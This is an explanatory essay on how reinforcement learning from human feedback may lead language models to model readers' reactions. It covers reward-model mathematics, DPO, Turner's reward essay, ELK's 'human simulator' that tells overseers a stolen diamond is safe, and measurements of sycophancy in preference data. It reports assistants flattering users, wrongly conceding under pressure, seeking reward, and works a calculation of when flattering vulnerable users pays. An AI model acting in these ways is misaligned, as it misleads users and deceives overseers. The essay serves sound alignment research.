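# How language models trained on human feedback model people's reactions to their text

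## Training on human feedback and three accounts of what it teaches

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce text that people rate highly. Developers train a scoring model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

Since the score depends on how people respond to text, a model trained this way might learn to predict those responses. It might also learn something much simpler, such as a habit of opening with praise, which gets the same ratings without predicting what anyone will feel.

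A beginner might paste a poem into a chat window, mention that she started writing last month, and ask for an opinion. The poem is weak. It rhymes "night" with "light" twice and compares the moon to a pearl. The model could reply warmly, praising the feeling in the lines and encouraging her to keep going, or it could say frankly that the rhymes are forced and the images clichéd. Whether her likely reaction affects which reply she gets is a hard question, and answering it starts with how the training works.

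### From web text to a trained assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust a neural network until it predicts well which token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, John McCain and an internet gambling law. Tülu 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through later stages of training, gave the name and the dates in office and stopped.

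Web text is full of people reacting to one another. A forum thread might contain a novice's poem, a stranger's harsh criticism and the novice's hurt reply, and during pretraining the model learns to predict that reply along with the rest of the thread. A base model can therefore learn a good deal about how people take criticism before any training on human feedback.

Developers next train the model on prompts paired with good answers, so that it learns to act as an assistant. From this stage on, they usually stop training it to predict the user's words. As Lambert explains, the training code masks the user's messages, so only the assistant's tokens count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If the poet replied that the comments stung, her message could serve as context for the model's next answer, but how well the model predicted her message would not affect the loss.

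RLHF proper begins when a rater, often a paid worker, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this step for InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose method ChatGPT largely inherited. Some early interfaces offered raters an eight-point scale, but training reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers, so a rater who slightly preferred the warm reply counted the same as one who found the frank reply cruel. The chosen answer can also be wrong, because the rater only has to prefer it to the other one.

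Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. They use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. Each competitor has a hidden strength, and its chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score gives the form that RLHF uses:

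P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) is the reward model's score for A as an answer to x. P is the probability that a rater picks A over B. The logistic function σ converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718.

Suppose the reward model scores the warm reply to the poet at 1.5 and the frank reply at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model gives a 73 per cent probability that a rater will choose the warm reply. A difference of 2 would make it 88 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73 per cent. The loss on each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the warm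 reply and 1.31 if the rater chose the frank one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss across all the comparisons.

The formula has no term for the rater or the reader. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) states the standard assumption that a single reward function underlies the annotators' choices, and that function takes only a prompt and an answer. The reader can affect the result only through what the prompt reveals about her, which in the poet's case is her poem and her remark that she started last month.

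In the last step the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the language model at this point the policy, meaning a rule for choosing outputs. They look for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) )

E is the average over training prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes to them, and the penalty is also averaged over those prompts. π(·|x) is the policy's probability distribution over possible answers to x, and π₀(·|x) is the distribution for the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference, and it is zero when they match. The number β sets how heavily the penalty counts.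 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats β as the control on drift, and a larger β keeps the policy nearer to its starting point. Developers want that restraint because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy pushed hard enough to score well will exploit the reward model's errors.

In theory, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy responds to the poem with only warm or frank replies, each half the time. If the warm reply's reward is higher by 1 and β is 0.5, the odds of warmth grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and warm replies rise from 50 per cent to 88 per cent. Real training only approximates this. The calculation also gives only how often each text appears, not how the network produces it. A network could reach 88 per cent by predicting the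 poet's disappointment, by predicting a score, or by responding warmly whenever it detects the word "poem".

In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer has no influence on which prompt comes next. The episode ends when the answer is scored, so the user never replies to it.

### The people and programs behind the score

Saying that such a model writes "for people" lumps together several parties. The reader is the person who will read the text, which in a chat means the user. The rater is a person who compares or scores outputs to make training data. The reward model is a network that imitates raters' choices. The grader is whatever assigns the score in a given round of training or testing. It can be a reward model, another language model following written instructions, or a program such as a software test suite.

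*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, gives a similar list of the people its method aligns a model to. The list includes the labelers who made the comparisons, the researchers who wrote the labelers' instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and the customers whose prompts supplied the data, along with some of those customers' end users. The paper adds that the customers do not represent everyone who uses language models.

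A hired rater did not write the beginner's poem, so she has no pride at stake. She may still pick the warm reply because she imagines how a beginner would feel. In that case, the training data contain her guess about the beginner's reaction. Or she may pick it because it is longer and better laid out. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answers. Separating the roles might reduce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user who needs correction or qualification.

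Sometimes the person who reads a model's response also rates it. Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that one update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on those ratings. To the extent that such ratings determine the reward, a model that predicts the user's reaction is also predicting its reward.

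Human choices now supply only part of the score. OpenAI describes a mix of reward signals that cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users, among other things. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. Automated grading is appealing because it is cheap. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. He thinks developers still use human data, though the exact balance in leading models is unknown. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while models' judgements are consistent but biased. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code. For tasks without such a check, developers increasingly have a language model mark answers against a rubric,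 a list of criteria for a particular prompt. For the poem, the criteria might be that the reply names a specific weakness and suggests one revision.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training without the conventional reward model, which outputs a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers trained the policy to grade its own outputs, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. A network that grades comments on poems as well as writing them gets direct practice at judging, though this doesn't show that the practice affects its writing.

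### Habit, grader or reader

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were often more positive when the user claimed to have written the piece or to like it. At least three accounts of what training teaches a model are consistent with this result.

According to the habit account, training leaves the model with tendencies that earned high ratings, but the model doesn't predict anyone's reaction. For example, raters often scored praise highly when it followed "I wrote this", so the model became more likely to give praise there. The raters' reactions explain why the tendency exists, but play no part in computing the next reply.

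On the grader account, the model represents what its grader rewards and acts on that representation. The model praises the poet because it represents praise as something the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguishes this from habit, since a model can take actions that consistently earn reward without representing reward at all. The study reserves the term "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

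On the reader account, the model predicts how this particular reader will respond and writes accordingly. It writes warmly to the beginner because it predicts that a list of faults would discourage her. This prediction need not serve her interests, since the model could use it either to teach her tactfully or just to flatter her.

If the same poem comes instead from an editor who says she is choosing work for a magazine, the reader account predicts a franker reply than the beginner would get, because praise would do little to help her decide whether to accept it. The grader account predicts a change only if the model predicts that its grader wants something different for editors. The habit account can also predict a franker reply, since raters may have favoured frank answers in professional settings, and the word "editor" could trigger that style by association. A change of tone for the editor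 therefore rules out only a very crude habit of praising every poem. A better test would use an editor whose magazine prints deliberately terrible verse. A model that predicts reactions should predict that the pearl moon will delight her, and it is hard to see which existing habit would produce that prediction.

Suppose instead that the poet is still a beginner, but the model learns from documents about its training that its grader rewards bluntness. The grader account predicts a blunt reply, even to a beginner. The reader account predicts a warm reply, because nothing about the poet has changed. The habit account also predicts a warm reply, because past ratings built the tendency to be warm and learning a new fact about the grader doesn't undo it. These predictions assume that the model only reads about the grader's preference. If developers retrained the model with a grader that favoured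 bluntness, all three accounts would predict blunt replies.

More than one account can also be true of the same model. If the grader rewards user satisfaction, a model that tracks its grader can use predictions about users, such as the poet's disappointment, to predict its score. A model may also work differently in different settings. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training environments, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. They also explain that while the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that follows the grader typically produces the same output as one that follows the developer, so good behavior is little evidence of which one a model follows. Similarly, if the poet, the rater and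 the grader all favor warm replies, a warm reply is no evidence about which of them, if any, the model is tracking.

### Ability, representation and use

Talk of a model "modelling its reader" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

An experimenter could test whether the model can predict reactions on request by showing it the poem and the frank reply and asking how the beginner will answer. The model might have learned to do this from forum threads in pretraining alone, so a good forecast is little evidence of what RLHF taught unless someone also tests the model from before RLHF. It is even less evidence of what happens when the model is asked only to comment on the poem.

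To find out whether the model represents such a prediction while it is writing, researchers have to look at activity inside the network or, less dependably, at any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. Information about a reader is easy to mistake for a prediction of her reaction. The poet said that she had just started, so the network's activity probably represents her as a beginner in some form, but that is different from predicting that she will lose heart if the reply lists six faults.

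A network can hold information that has no influence on its output, so finding a prediction inside the model does not show that the model uses it. Suppose an experimenter could make the model expect the beginner poet to welcome harsh criticism while everything else stayed the same. If the reply became frank, the prediction had some influence on it. But it is hard to change only the prediction. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the poet takes criticism well probably changes the prediction, but it also adds words that could trigger a habit.

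The reader account requires that a model represent the reader's likely reaction and use that representation while writing. Being able to predict the reaction when asked is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. A model might predict the poet's hurt perfectly when asked but never do so while drafting, or it might adjust well to its readers but describe them badly. The habit account is compatible with any level of ability, but a clear case of use would refute it for the setting in question. The same questions about ability, representation and use apply to the grader account, with the grader's verdict in place of the poet's reaction. The grader account is easier to test because researchers can specify a grader's preferences and then reverse them, which they can't do with a poet's.

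## Theoretical arguments on whether training on approval produces a model of the reader

The formula for the best policy in RLHF, which reweights each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), can also be solved for the reward r. Comparing a model's probabilities before and after training therefore lets anyone calculate which rewards would make the trained model the best possible policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which built a training method on this fact, has the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The mathematics shows that such rewards can be calculated from the two models, which is a much weaker claim than that the network predicts approval whenever it writes.

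### Recovering a reward from a policy

With π* for the best policy, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the formula as

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x), the rescaling factor, is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer y. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which credits the solution to Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, rearranges it to put the reward on the left:

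r(x, y) = β · ln( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

Nobody can add up Z over every possible answer. But Z is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it disappears when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β · [ ln( π*(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − ln( π*(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ]

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on this difference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) therefore fits the policy directly to raters' choices, with no separate reward model. Researchers call β · ln( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) the implicit reward of a policy π.

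Suppose a model gave the beginner's poem a warm reply 10 per cent of the time before training and 40 per cent after it, and otherwise always gave the same frank reply. Training made the warm reply 4 times as likely and the frank one two-thirds as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.39 and −0.41, a difference of 1.79. If β is 0.5, multiplying by it gives a reward difference of about 0.90 in favour of the warm reply. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would pick the warm reply 71 per cent of the time, but the trained model still writes the frank one more often. The implicit reward depends on the factor by which training changed each probability, so it can favour an answer that the model rarely gives.

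An outside observer can calculate a language model's implicit reward by comparing the model with another one, and the network need not do this calculation itself. The calculation works for any two models. Someone could train a language model further on shipping forecasts and then compute its implicit reward for shipping forecasts, even though nobody had rated anything. Where people did give ratings, the implicit reward describes the raters' choices, and it reflects a reader's reaction to the text only as far as that reaction affected those choices.

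In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the implicit reward behaves like a judgement about what an answer means. They trained two kinds of scorer from the same language models, on the same data with the same loss. The explicit kind was an ordinary reward model, which computes its score from the network's hidden representation, the internal numbers that encode the prompt and answer. The implicit kind used the log ratio above. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with some statement. The researchers wrote four answers that expressed agreement, marked as chosen, and four that expressed disagreement, marked as rejected.

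The explicit and implicit scorers both learned to rank the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of those answers, the explicit scorers still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Training had made the implicit scorers tend to rank new wordings in the wrong order, roughly because words that fit the same slot share a fixed total probability, so making one agreeing word more likely can make its synonyms less likely.

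Anyone who predicted that the poet would enjoy "What a lovely poem" would expect her to enjoy "This is beautiful" too. The implicit scorers had instead learned something much closer to a preference for particular strings. That fits the habit account, but I don't consider it strong evidence.

The explicit scorers started from the same language models, so the hidden representations did separate agreement from disagreement regardless of wording. After training on general chat preferences, the implicit scorers did worse than the explicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but as well or better on mathematics and code. All of the scorers learned from fixed pairs of answers, whereas a policy in RLHF gets scores for many wordings of its own, which may weaken the effect.

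Razin and colleagues also found that a model can rank answers accurately without being able to write correct ones. They gave implicit scorers a puzzle that asks for a closed route through a network of points, visiting each point once. The scorers told correct routes from wrong ones with 99 per cent accuracy on new puzzles but could not produce a single correct route.

### What a reward changes inside a network

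Since the probabilities leave the underlying process open, the next place to look is the training step itself. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay on the Alignment Forum, starts there. It concerns policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, the optimiser in much RLHF work. In their simplest form, these methods sample an answer y and move the network's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

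r(x, y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

The second factor is the direction that the parameters must move to make that answer more likely. The reward only scales the step, or reverses it if the reward is negative. The network never receives the reward as an input.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens the routines that recognise rubbish and grab it. If the robot tidies in a blue room, nobody expects it to learn to act on the thought that tidying leads to blue walls. Turner sees no better reason to expect it to learn to act on the thought that tidying leads to reward.

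A common reply is that training selects networks for high reward, so it should produce networks that pursue reward. Turner thinks this argument would apply equally to anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. In the poet's case, praise after the words "I wrote this" could be what always accompanies reward.

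His conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. By "reward optimizer" he means an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A model could represent what raters like, and use that while writing, without meeting this definition. In November 2022 he also corrected the essay's original claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which he now says is not true in general. He revised it to say that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

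In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour that policy over time. Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback, arguing that a rater's scores always differ a little from any simple goal, so a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest. Steve Byrnes replied that "slightly better" may not be enough, since regularisation (pressure on the network towards simpler solutions, for example) could favour a policy with a slightly lower score. The dispute extends to other kinds of reinforcement learning. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records the writer Gwern's view that reward is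 the target for a broad range of algorithms.

These arguments are all about the score, so they bear directly on the grader account, but they bear on the reader account only where the score depends on how the reader reacts. Much also depends on a case that Turner's essay sets aside, in which training starts from a pretrained language model. Turner notes that this changes which computations are present at the outset, in ways he had not yet tried to analyse. An untrained robot has no computations about its trainer for a reward to strengthen, whereas a language model has already been trained on an enormous amount of text in which people react to things.

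### Predictions from before the first rating

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that pretraining teaches a model about people. In his account, predicting the next word sometimes leads a model to infer the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of other people mentioned in it, and these inferences then affect what the model writes.

Andreas illustrates this with a made-up encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and a third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors, and trained a small recurrent network only to predict the text. Halfway through an article, a linear probe on the network's internal state could identify the type of author with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's starting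 state to the average for type A authors, it produced articles consistent with A 89 per cent of the time. So the network had represented the type of author and used that representation to produce text.

Andreas also describes an experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single neuron came to track whether the reviewer liked the product. It predicted the reviewers' ratings, which the network had never seen, with 92 per cent accuracy. Setting the neuron's value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

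These are models of authors. Concluding that language models also model readers takes a further inference, though a fairly natural one. In a forum thread, the author of a message has often read the previous one, as when the poet answers a stranger's criticism.

During pretraining, however, predicting the poet's hurt reply helps most once the criticism is over and her message begins. During the criticism, the network has to predict the critic's words. A tactful critic chooses words with the poet's reaction in mind, so predicting them well might involve some indirect representation of that reaction, or it might require only familiarity with how tactful people write. Andreas warns that the experiments he surveys reveal only narrow aspects of belief and intention, with no general-purpose representation of either.

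Turner argues against assuming that reward creates a model of approval, but this doesn't rule out one that the language model learned in pretraining. If the language model already predicts the poet's reaction while it writes, and the prediction makes high-scoring replies more likely, rewards can strengthen the prediction's influence. Rewards can also strengthen a simple association between "I wrote this" and praise, if the association produces those replies instead.

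### Simulating the person who marks the answer

Training can also fail to distinguish a model that reports what it knows from one that predicts what people will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People watch the videos and supply the training answers, but only for simple cases where they are confident about what happened.

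Two different reporters would fit those answers. The "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Both give the same answers to the training questions, and so have the same loss, unless the people who answered those questions made mistakes. In that case the simulator has the lower loss, because it copies the mistakes.

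The people who label the videos correspond to raters. If raters who know little about verse think the pearl moon is original, a model that predicts their opinion will outscore one that gives its own, better-informed view. The higher-scoring model would clearly be modelling an evaluator's beliefs, but it wouldn't need to model the poet's feelings.

Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training more likely to produce the translator. Penalising complexity seems promising, since the simulator needs a model of human reasoning and the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones. But if the predictor is big enough, the dictionary could become more complex than the model of a human. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness if human reasoning about the training questions takes little computation to imitate. Alignment Research Center's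 *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers respond strongly to changes in the predictor's state. A simulator could also earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a viewer would think possible.

A language model may be especially prone to the problem, because pretraining gives it extensive practice predicting what people say and conclude, which would make simulation easy. Still, the report is a worst-case analysis, in which describing one plausible case where a training method fails is enough to reject it, however unlikely that case is. The report shows that training on human judgements can fail to exclude the human simulator, but it doesn't estimate how often the simulator would appear. Both of its reporters also fit the training data perfectly, whereas a real model that fits its data imperfectly could learn something cruder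 than either, such as giving the answer that sounds more confident.

### When telling people apart pays

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* provides some experimental evidence on when networks learn about those they interact with. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained small recurrent networks, which process no language, to make soup in a cooking game with other programs as partners. One job was to put ingredients in the pot and the other was to serve the soup. Partners differed in how fast they did each job, and the trained agent could decide which job its partner did. It earned reward only for the soup and, early on, for steps towards making it, but never for identifying its partner's strengths.

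The agents still learned how fast their partners were at each job. Using linear probes, the researchers could read these speeds from an agent's memory, and the readings improved as a game went on. When the researchers swapped in a partner with the opposite strengths halfway through a game, soup production recovered, and the agent mostly gave the new partner the job that partner was faster at.

When agents met the same range of partners but could not assign the jobs, probes recovered much less about the partners' speeds. They still recovered some information, so "only when it matters" slightly overstates the result. Agents trained with a single partner had never needed to tell partners apart, yet their memories held more about partners' speeds than those of agents that could not assign jobs. This is harder to explain, but some of the information may be a by-product of assigning work and seeing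 what happens. The probes show only that the information was present, though the agents' choice of jobs suggests that they used it.

Standard RLHF provides less of this pressure because the episode ends before the reader can respond. A model could still score higher by adapting to its reader if the prompt reveals something about her that affects the score. An invented example illustrates how large the gain could be.

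Suppose a share p of readers reward flattery with +1 and the rest punish it with −1, while a plain answer earns 0 from everyone. The model identifies each reader's type correctly with probability a, and flatters only those it identifies as receptive. It gains 1 from each receptive reader it identifies and loses 1 for each of the others it mistakes for receptive, so its average reward is

p·a − (1 − p)(1 − a) = a + p − 1

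Suppose p is 0.02, the share of vulnerable users in one experiment with simulated users. Flattering only the readers the model identifies as vulnerable then increases its reward only if its accuracy, a, exceeds 0.98. At 95 per cent accuracy, the model would lose 0.03 per reader and would do better to answer everyone plainly. If most readers enjoy flattery, selective flattery must instead do better than flattering everyone, which yields a reward of 2p − 1 per reader.

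| Share who reward flattery | Best policy without telling readers apart | Accuracy needed to beat it | Most that telling them apart can add, per reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Plain answers, earning 0 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 20% | Plain answers, earning 0 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 50% | Either, earning 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90% | Flatter everyone, earning 0.80 | 90% | 0.10 |

Telling readers apart is most useful when they are evenly divided. In every row, the model has to beat the accuracy it would get by assuming that everyone belongs to the majority. A larger reward for flattering receptive readers can lower the required accuracy. At p = 0.02, raising that reward from 1 to 10 would lower it from 98 to about 83 per cent.

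The 98 per cent figure is also less demanding than it sounds, because a model that treats every reader as unreceptive is already right 98 per cent of the time. Suppose a certain phrase appears in the messages of one in 10 receptive readers and one in 1,000 others. Among 100,000 readers, 2,000 are receptive, and 200 of those use the phrase, as do 98 of the rest. A model that flatters only the people who use the phrase makes a small net gain of 200 − 98 = 102 points, even though it misses nine-tenths of the receptive readers.

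All of this assumes that the score differs between the two types of reader. If a hired rater or a reward model gives flattery the same score whoever receives it, the model gets no extra reward for telling readers apart.

Even where adapting to the reader increases reward, a model can do so by habitually responding to a telltale phrase, without predicting anyone's reaction. Prediction works better when the signs of receptiveness are too varied for a short list of cues, or when readers combine traits in ways that training never covered, like the editor who collects terrible verse. If the model already learned to predict reactions during pretraining, a small gain in reward might be enough to bring that ability into use. If feedback training had to build the ability from scratch for 2 per cent of readers, the most it could gain in this example would be 0.02 points per reader, averaged over all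 readers, and a simpler habit could gain some of that first.

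## What human raters reward, measured in preference data

A model can benefit from distinguishing between readers only if its score depends on who is reading. Records of raters' choices give some indication of whether it does, but they usually don't include the raters' reasons. A model that learned about people only from these records would have to infer those reasons from the choices.

### Early evidence that ratings favour agreement

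Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that five assistants (two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2) praised a passage more when the user said they liked it and criticised it more when the user said they disliked it. In one example, Claude 2 praised an argument about the colour of the sun to a user who liked it, but told a user who disliked it that the same argument rested on a flawed premise. Echoing the user's opinion could produce both answers, whereas praising everything could not produce the second.

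The assistants also gave in to mild pressure. When the researchers replied to answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, an assistant's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent.

All five assistants had gone through training on human feedback, so the researchers looked for the cause in the feedback itself. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic had collected, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was better written and which agreed more with the user's beliefs. They then fitted this model to the choices:

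P(A beats B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is a weight learned from the data, and σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In effect, the researchers replaced the reward model's single unexplained score with a sum of named features. The sum correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of choices on pairs held out of training, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

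No single feature made a difference of more than about 6 percentage points to the probability that raters would choose an answer. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the most predictive. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful answers.

A further experiment tested answers that agreed with a mistaken user against answers that corrected the mistake. The researchers collected 266 common misconceptions, generated 4,096 agreeing answers for each, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers without internet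 access also tended to choose the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

These crowdworkers probably chose the false answers because they found them convincing. The answers weren't flattering them, since the misconceptions were the users' and not their own. Training on such choices encourages a model to learn what a non-expert will believe, as the human simulator does in the diamond example.

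### Manner, substance and whether the user is right

The preference the regression found for answers that match users' beliefs may partly be a preference for correct answers, since a user who believes something true should get agreement. It may also partly be a preference for politeness.

*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face" too much. Face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others. This definition let the researchers study requests for personal advice, which often have no correct answer to compare with. In 1,404 such requests from three preference datasets, the preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect, hedged language than the rejected answers. The preferred answers were no more likely to accept a doubtful premise, or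 to suggest only coping and reflection when the user might need to act.

Validation and hedging mostly affect how advice is worded, whereas accepting a premise or avoiding action changes the advice itself. So these raters seem to have rewarded gentle wording without clearly rewarding softer advice. In the poet's case, they would prefer somewhat softened criticism, which she may well need, but would not particularly prefer that the criticism be left out.

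Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examine whether agreeing with the user was warranted in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, meaning that the model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment when it should correct, qualify or resist it.

The grader is a prompted language model. It first finds each claim the user makes and assigns it a validity label, such as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, or a personal experience that nobody else can verify. It also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm a mistaken response could do. It then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-point scale, from a strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). Fixed rules use the validity label and the type of response to decide whether to flag inappropriate agreement. Confirming a true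 claim scores 6 and raises no flag. Helping a user write an application that exaggerates her qualifications can raise one, even if the model never says she is qualified.

Three of the study's authors checked the grader by labelling 299 responses. The grader matched their majority label on 275 (92 per cent), and in all 24 disagreements it flagged a response that they considered fine. The three discussed conflicting cases before settling their labels, which makes this a slightly easier test than it sounds. On 99 further examples with labels agreed by five experts, the grader was right 92.9 per cent of the time. Because the 24 disagreements all went in the same direction, the grader's absolute rates of inappropriate agreement are probably somewhat too high, but comparisons between two sets of answers should be less affected.

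### What three datasets reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the grader to three datasets whose raters had quite different tasks. For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers imagined they had written the request and chose the more helpful answer. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users ask a question and vote between two answers, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, a project meant to capture differences in values, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. After discarding conversations in which the user made no claim, the researchers had 41,783 graded instances. They split each four-way choice into pairs.

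| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Ties are the most common result in every dataset, and many of the clearest gaps in favor of agreeable answers come from cases where the user is right. On valid factual claims, where the agreeable answer is mostly also the accurate one, the gap is 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. If raters had a strong general taste for being agreed with, the gaps should be much larger and should persist when the user is wrong.

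When the user is wrong, raters' preferences differ between datasets. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a one-sided account of a quarrel, Chatbot Arena's voters strongly favoured answers that took the user's side (a gap of +23.4 points), HH-RLHF's raters slightly favoured them (+3.4), and Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured answers that didn't (−2.3).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rater's role may explain this, since Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while annotators on a project about values may judge more reflectively. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions and in the models that answered them. Having both groups rate the same answers would test the explanation, but nobody has done this.

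Raters' apparent preference for agreement may partly be a dislike of being corrected without cause. When only one of two answers in Chatbot Arena wrongly challenged the user, voters rejected it by almost three to one (6.3 per cent of all pairs against 2.2 per cent). When only one answer agreed inappropriately, they favoured it by only about five to four (10.9 per cent of all pairs against 8.8 per cent).

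These findings weaken the claim that human ratings generally teach flattery, but they don't refute it. Preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to agree inappropriately, by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The study interprets these small differences as a sign that the preference for agreement fades when agreement is unwarranted. But the differences are small largely because the two answers in most pairs don't differ on this measure. In HH-RLHF, the grader flagged exactly one answer as inappropriately agreeable in 15.2 per cent of pairs, and raters chose the flagged answer 58 per cent of the time. Among all HH-RLHF pairs in which one answer was more agreeable, they chose that answer 59 per cent of the time, so their preference for agreement was about as strong when it was unwarranted.

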